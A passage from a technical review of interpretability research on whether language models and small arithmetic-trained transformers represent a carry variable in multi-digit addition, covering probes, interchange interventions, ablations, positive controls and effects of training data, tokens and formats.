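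The predictions for columns that add to nine depend on how a model writes its answer. If it writes 402 as one token, the nine in the tens column of 147 + 255 makes no difference. An estimate of 399 and a last digit of 2 still give 402, and the estimate is no more likely to be too far off than it is for 147 + 235. Llama 3 8B's perfect scores on such sums are consistent with this, but a working carry could also explain them.

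A model that writes one digit at a time may have to choose the first digit using only an estimate of the sum's size. A small error in the estimate is most likely to make that digit wrong when the tens digits add to nine, so the errors that Baeumel and colleagues observed in Mistral and Gemma could occur in a model that doesn't compute a carry.

Errors of exactly ten are also ambiguous. Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's errors on their sums, and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's, were multiples of ten. A model that misses a carry from the units will be off by ten, but so can a model that gets the last digit right and estimates the size of the sum poorly.

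Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the two explanations on GPT-J. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. If missed carries had caused the low answers, the units digits in those sums should have added to ten or more unusually often, but this was not significantly more common than in the other errors. The test covered more than 440 low answers, enough to reveal a strong link. They attribute the errors to the final step, where GPT-J gives high scores to many numbers with the right last digit. The test makes missed carries an unlikely cause of the errors, but a model with a reliable carry and a faulty final step would give the same result.

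The evidence for all these accounts comes from short sums. The largest addends were 99 in the work on Haiku and the helix, 100 in Feucht and colleagues' experiments, 260 for GPT-2-XL and 300 in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. In sums this short, a carry can pass through at most one column that adds to nine. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* cautions that models with single-digit tokens may work differently. For ten-digit sums, a single estimate of the total would have to be implausibly precise.

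### A carry under another description

One reply is that these methods still contain a carry. If all we know is that the last digit of 36 + 59 is 5, the units digits could add to either 5 or 15. Choosing 95 over 85 amounts to deciding that they add to 15, which means the units column carries. Any network that adds correctly must distinguish columns that carry from columns that don't, just as the schoolbook rule does.

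Anyone who knows the digits and the answer can work out the carry, as 9 − 3 − 5 = 1, but this doesn't make the carry a variable in the computation. Column addition uses the carry to get the tens digit, while the size method gets the tens digit from the size and the carry is a by-product. The swap from 21 + 42 distinguishes the two methods, because it gives 85 in a network with a carry variable and 65 in one that uses size.

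The reply is stronger against the carry potential that Wen and colleagues propose for Qwen3-4B, which leaves out a column's own digits, unlike an estimate of the whole total. If the model computes this potential separately, rounds it down and adds the result to the column's digits, it has a carry variable that starts as a continuous estimate.

Wen and colleagues used their probes to correct the model's answers. They decoded the carry potential and the last digit of the column's own sum, and checked whether the model's digit fitted any carry within 0.1 of the decoded potential. If it didn't, they replaced it with the digit computed from the two probes. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. The correction takes place outside the network, so it shows that the information is available but doesn't show that Qwen combines it this way.

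Haiku's lookup features are a borderline case. The feature for 6 and 9 identifies a pair of digits that always produces a carry, so a probe could read the carry from it, but in the traced paths it affects only the last digit. If it also affected the tens digit, it would act as a carry for that pair, and other features would have to do the same for the remaining pairs that add to ten or more. The carry would then be spread across many features, and a linear swap could isolate it only if they all moved the hidden state in a common direction.

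## Small transformers trained only on arithmetic

Researchers have found a carry variable in several small transformers trained only on arithmetic. It should be easier to find in these networks than in Llama, Mistral or Olmo, because researchers choose the training sums and can test the networks part by part.

### A single layer

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analysed a one-layer transformer with three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers, with one token per digit. The model was trained on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so it can't simply have memorised the answers.

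Once the model has read the equals sign, its heads work through the columns from left to right. At each step, they read three neighbouring columns. When the model is about to compute the thousands digit, for example, its parts do the following:

| Part | Column it reads | What it supplies | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third head | Thousands | The last digit of the column's digit sum | 10 |
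| Second head | Hundreds | Whether the digits add to ten or more, to nine, or to less | 3 |
| First head | Tens | Whether the digits add to ten or more | 2 |
| MLP | None | The answer digit for each combination | 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 |

The thousands digit goes up by one if the hundreds digits add to ten or more, or if they add to nine and the tens digits add to ten or more. Removing the third head raised the loss (the training error) on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the other two raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez inferred the MLP's role from the fact that it is large enough for all 60 combinations, but they did not test this.

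These rules use the two columns to the right of each digit, one more than the lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues proposed for Mistral and Gemma. They fail on 77,778 + 22,222 = 100,000, where the units digits add to 10 and every other column adds to nine, so the carry has to pass through four columns. For the thousands digit, the hundreds and tens columns both add to nine, which the model treats as no carry, so it writes 9 instead of 0. Applied to every column, the rules give 99,000.

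In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar sub-tasks in a one-layer model they trained on uniformly random digits. The model also had trouble learning cascading carries, which they attribute to each head covering only three adjacent digits.

### Two layers and three classes of column

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, added a second layer. They describe the resulting algorithm with four sub-tasks:

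- **Column sum (SA):** the last digit of the sum of the column's two digits.
- **Local carry (SC):** 1 if the two digits add to ten or more, and 0 otherwise. It ignores any incoming carry.
- **Column class (ST):** "carry" if the digits add to ten or more, "nine" if they add to exactly nine, and "no carry" if they add to eight or less.
- **Resolved carry (SV):** the column's true outgoing carry, once the columns to its right have settled any nines.

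To resolve a carry, the algorithm keeps a column's class unless that class is "nine", in which case it uses the result from the next column to the right. A "nine" in the units column counts as no carry because no carry can enter that column. The next table applies this rule to 555,555,555 + 444,444,448, where a carry from the units column passes through eight nines.

| Column | Digits | Column sum | Local carry | Class | Resolved carry | Answer digit |
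|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 8 | 3 | 1 | Carry | 1 | 3 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | 9 | 0 | Nine | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the next seven | 5 + 4 | 9 | 0 | Nine | 1 | 0 |
| Leading digit | None | None | None | None | None | 1 |

Each answer digit comes from adding the resolved carry from the right to the column sum and keeping only the last digit. The last resolved carry becomes the leading 1, so the answer is 1,000,000,003. With local carries alone, only the tens digit would receive a carry, and the answer would be 999,999,903. The one-layer model's rules would give 999,999,003.

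The network writes the leading digit first, but it can prepare while reading the second number because it can classify a column as soon as it has both digits. In the five-digit model, the classes of the hundreds and tens columns appear at the tokens for the second number's hundreds and tens digits. Quirke and colleagues rejected two other hypotheses about the algorithm before arriving at this one.

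The latest version of the paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, covers 46 models: 16 that only add, 7 that only subtract and 23 that do both. Of these, 29 exceed 99.99% accuracy. They have around 10 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the language models in the earlier experiments. These are the results for the models that only add, all with three heads per layer:

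| Digits per number | Layers | Wrong answers per million sums |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 12,621 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 7 to 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 11 to 13 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| 14 | 2 | 199 |
| 15 | 2 | 10 |

A million random sums are enough to include some long cascades. Quirke and colleagues put their deepest class of cascade at about 3 in 10,000 sums for ten-digit numbers, or about 300 in a million, so a model that failed on all of them could not have scored zero errors.

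### Swapping the deciding carry

Quirke and colleagues also ran interchange interventions. Whether a carry reaches an answer digit depends on the nearest column to its right whose digits don't add to nine. In the nine-digit example, that is the units column for all the other digits. If the second number ended in 3 instead of 8, the units would add to 8 and all the zeros would become nines: 555,555,555 + 444,444,443 = 999,999,998.

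Quirke and colleagues report that when they swapped only the deciding carry between two sums, only the answer digit that depended on it changed. That digit did not change in matched control swaps, where the two sums had the same deciding carry. They report this for 5-, 6-, 8-, 10- and 13-digit models, although their overview of methods lists the swap only for the 6- and 8-digit models that they studied most closely.

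They give more detail for a six-digit model that both adds and subtracts, in which a group of three heads in the last layer delivers the borrow, the counterpart of the carry in subtraction. Swapping the output of the whole group changed the answer digit in 100% of cases, compared with 0% for the controls. The heads attend to the digits of lower columns, so they probably don't deliver a finished answer digit.

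These swaps come much closer to establishing a carry variable than the swaps in pretrained models do. After a swap, the network changes the right digit in the right direction, and only when the carry differs. But it does not pass the carry from column to column, as a person adding on paper does. Using linear probes in models that add 5- to 8-digit numbers, Quirke and colleagues found the resolved carry only at the point where the network outputs the answer digit that depends on it. The February 2025 version of their paper had described the network as resolving all the carries before it wrote the first digit.

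Quirke and colleagues also tested how the last layer combines the carry with the column sum. When they moved the carry input gradually from one value to the other, the output changed abruptly in all five model sizes. This part of the network treats the carry as on or off, unlike the continuous carry potential that Wen and colleagues propose for Qwen3-4B. The test doesn't show how the network represents the carry earlier in the network. In the models for 10 to 13 digits, the states for carry and no carry lie closer together, and Quirke and colleagues could not establish with probes where the carry comes from. They think these models may use a place-value code, in which distant columns count for less. Such a code would resemble the carry potential more than a row of separate bits.

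No single node, meaning one head or MLP layer at one token, is necessary for the carry. Removing one node often has little effect because others do the same job, but removing all the nodes that share a job does much more damage. This difference in damage was larger at 13 digits than at 5. Swapping any one of the three borrow heads did almost nothing. An eight-digit model of the same kind concentrates the delivery in one head, so redundancy varies between models.

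Redundancy also misled Quirke and colleagues, who had mapped the nodes involved in each sub-task by removing them one at a time. When they kept only the mapped nodes and disrupted the rest, the mixed models got some subtraction digits wrong, because the map had missed heads that mattered only as a group. Restoring about ten of these heads brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 94%, whereas adding the same number of random nodes barely helped.

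Both findings bear on the searches in pretrained models. Peixu and colleagues tested Mistral's heads one at a time and found effects of at most 0.02 for carries that pass through a nine. If several heads share that work, each would show little effect when tested alone. In the benchmark for two-digit addition, the search of Gemma covered only the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt. If Gemma resolves the carry later, just before writing the digit that needs it, the search would miss it.

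### A positive control with 4-bit numbers

The low benchmark scores for the carry in Llama and Gemma would mean little if DAS and similar methods could never find a carry. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) provides a check, using a small recurrent network trained to add two 4-bit binary numbers (0 to 15). Unlike a transformer, the network reads one column at a time, starting with the units, and keeps a single state of 16 numbers between columns. It adds all 256 possible pairs correctly.

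The causal model is column-by-column binary addition, and the search is for the carries out of the first three columns. Suppose the base input is 1 + 0 = 1 and the source input is 1 + 1 = 2. The units column carries only in the source. Copying just that carry into the base should leave the units bit at 1 and change the next bit to 1, giving binary 11, or 3. Copying the whole state after the first column would also change the units bit to 0, giving binary 10, or 2.

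Chang and colleagues compared DAS with their own method, PLOT, which learns no rotation. PLOT swaps each carry in the causal model and each part of the network's state, and records how each swap changes the output. An optimal-transport calculation, which matches two collections with the smallest total mismatch, then pairs carries with parts whose swaps have similar effects. The parts can be blocks of neurons or principal components. PLOT can search all columns at once, or pick a column first and then search within its state.

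| Method | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|
| PLOT, neurons, one stage | 77% |
| PLOT, neurons, two stages | 79% |
| PLOT, principal components, one stage | 90% |
| PLOT, principal components, two stages | 94% |
| DAS | 99% |

Pairs with different carries and pairs with the same carry each count for half of these scores, so a swap that does nothing would score 50%. Chang and colleagues modelled their pairs on the benchmark where DAS reached at most 65% for Llama's carry. The network has not yet read the higher columns when the swap takes place, so copying a finished answer can't explain the high scores here.

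The methods can therefore find a carry where there is one. But the recurrent network is an easy case, because all its information about earlier columns has to pass through those 16 numbers. A transformer can attend to the digits directly, so it doesn't have to store a carry in one place. The control doesn't show that DAS would find a carry in a large transformer that resolves it late or spreads it over many heads.

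### Sums longer than those in training

Training on arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee reliable carrying. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), Jelassi, Wu and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to five digits and tested them on longer ones. The best models got 99.9% of 10-digit sums and 98.3% of 15-digit sums right, but at most 21.3% of 20-digit sums.

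Jelassi and colleagues found that a variant that reached 57% on 20-digit sums failed almost only where at least three columns carried, two of them in a row. This alone is weak evidence of trouble with carries, because about 98.5% of random 20-digit sums contain two carries in a row. Further carries and longer runs had no additional effect, and the errors clustered in the two highest digits. If the model were losing carries from one column to the next, longer runs should have been harder. The unfamiliar length of the numbers may have caused many of these errors.

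Models that assign each token a fixed position scored no more than 3.1% on six-digit sums. They also failed to generalise to longer sums when Jelassi and colleagues had them add each column separately and drop the carry. Models that use the distance between tokens could generalise on this task. The fixed-position models had apparently learned addition separately for each position.

### More carries in the training data

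Small networks may differ from pretrained models because their training forces them to carry. Ordinary text rarely contains long sums, let alone sums with long cascades of carries. Quirke and colleagues modified 60% of their training sums to make rare cases more common, for example by changing digits so that more columns added to nine.

However, a network can learn to carry without such help. Kruthoff, who found some of the same heads as Peixu and colleagues in larger models, first studied two-layer networks trained on ordinary three-digit sums with totals below 1,000. All six training runs reached perfect accuracy. The first layer separates columns that add to ten or more from those that don't, and treats a sum of nine as a special case. A head in the second layer helps determine where a carry is needed, and the last MLP adds it.

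When Kruthoff removed that MLP, the networks still got at least 89% of the digits right where no carry was due. Where a carry was due, they got at most 14% right, and adding 1 corrected nearly all the wrong digits. In the network Kruthoff examined most closely, removing about 86 of the MLP's neurons was enough to eliminate carrying while leaving other sums intact. This evidence comes from removal rather than swaps, but the errors are far more specific than general damage would cause.

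Quirke and colleagues report that giving the one-layer model more examples of cascading carries sped up training but did not lower the final loss. Adding heads to the single layer didn't help, nor did using two layers with two heads each. The smallest network that did clearly better had two layers with three heads each. Pretrained models have dozens of layers, so a lack of depth can't explain their errors.

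Peixu and colleagues ran the closest test in pretrained models. After they fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama 2, the models used new heads for long carries. This is consistent with the idea that pretraining includes too few long carries. But fine-tuning also narrowed the models' task and gave them a uniform format, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing more long carries.

### Tokens and formats

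The small transformers in these experiments use one token per digit, but so do Mistral and Gemma, which often fail when the digits in a column sum to nine. Single-digit tokens are therefore not enough to produce a reliable carry.

Putting spaces between digits can greatly improve accuracy. Satariyan and colleagues, whose carry swap in a multiplication model was described earlier, trained the same small architecture with and without these spaces. With spaces, three runs got 89%, 80% and 78% of products of two four-digit numbers right. Without spaces, a single run got 1% right. Both formats used single-digit tokens and training data in which every number of carries was well represented, so these two features together were not enough to ensure high accuracy.

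Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the space before each answer digit gives the model a position dedicated to computing that digit. In the successful models, the hidden states at that space represent the incoming carries, which can be as large as 30 in multiplication, as points around a ring. The spaces also give the model more tokens at which to compute and may help it align the columns. They have not yet distinguished between these explanations. They also note that pretrained models never trained on a format with a dedicated place for the carry, but small adders succeed without spaces, so addition doesn't require one.

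Fixed lengths may also help. Quirke and colleagues pad every number with zeros, so each column always occupies the same two positions and a head can learn which positions to attend to. A pretrained model has to find the columns in numbers of any length and in many wordings. Kruthoff's results suggest that a network can depend strongly on a fixed length. Networks trained on three-digit sums solved only 10% to 15% of six-digit sums, but adding 100 six-digit sums to the training set brought them close to perfect. Nobody has tested whether varied lengths and wordings would stop a small network from forming a carry variable.

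*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) gives a hand-built transformer layer with separate dimensions for the column sum and the carry. The layer shows that a transformer can represent a carry, but not that training will produce one that does. The same limit applies to the adders that an AI agent wrote into small Qwen models.

### One task or several

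A small adder can use all its parts for addition, while a language model must use the same parts for many other tasks. Quirke and colleagues tested a modest version of this explanation by copying the weights of trained adders into new models, most of them larger, and training them on 80% subtraction and 20% addition.

The new models kept the carry and used most of the copied nodes for both addition and subtraction. Nodes that had classified columns for carries learned to classify them for borrows too. In one model with 48 copied nodes, 42 still contributed to addition, 40 to subtraction with a positive answer and 29 to subtraction with a negative one. Models that learned both operations from scratch also shared nodes between them. The interchange tests gave the same results for carries and borrows in the 6- and 8-digit mixed models.

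Starting from a model trained to add did not consistently improve accuracy on subtraction. At ten digits, a model that started this way made 7 subtraction errors per million, compared with 295 for one trained from scratch. At eleven digits, it made 1,120 errors per million, compared with 13 for the one trained from scratch. The models also differ in size, training time or random seed, which makes the comparison less exact.

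In a six-digit mixed model, the two kinds of subtraction represent the borrow along nearly the same direction, but addition represents the carry along a very different one. The model thus shares nodes between operations but has no common carry-or-borrow variable. Learning a second operation evidently doesn't prevent a network from forming a carry. However, subtraction is so similar to addition that we can infer little from this about a model that also writes code and translates French.

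### An easier search

Pretrained models might contain a carry variable that is harder to find. The most accurate five-digit adder uses only 22 heads and 15 MLP layers, counted separately at each token, so a researcher can test them all. Mistral has 1,024 heads at every token. Another experiment shows that equally good adders can differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two four-layer transformers that add two-digit numbers correctly. One was trained to use as few attention connections as possible. In its first layer, each answer digit attends to the matching digits of the question, and in the second it attends to the carry information only when a carry is due. The ordinary model spreads its attention so widely that no such steps are visible. These attention patterns don't establish that both models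 compute the same carry, but they do show that even a tiny network can add correctly with diffuse attention.

Kruthoff also looked for the small networks' pattern in Llemma 7B. From about layer 15 onward, the model's hidden states separate columns that add to ten or more from those that don't. In some later layers, the hidden states instead group by whether a carry is due, most clearly at layer 25 for the third answer digit. Kruthoff calls the evidence suggestive. It comes from two-dimensional maps of the hidden states, so it has the same limits as a probe.

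DAS failed to find the carry in the same Llama model where it found the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions and the total of a sum, so model size alone can't explain the failed searches. A carry would be harder to find than either of these if several attention heads delivered it late, as in Quirke and colleagues' adders. Quirke and colleagues don't claim that their results transfer to large language models. They cite Claude 3.5 Haiku's separate paths for the size of the answer and its last digit as evidence that those models add differently.
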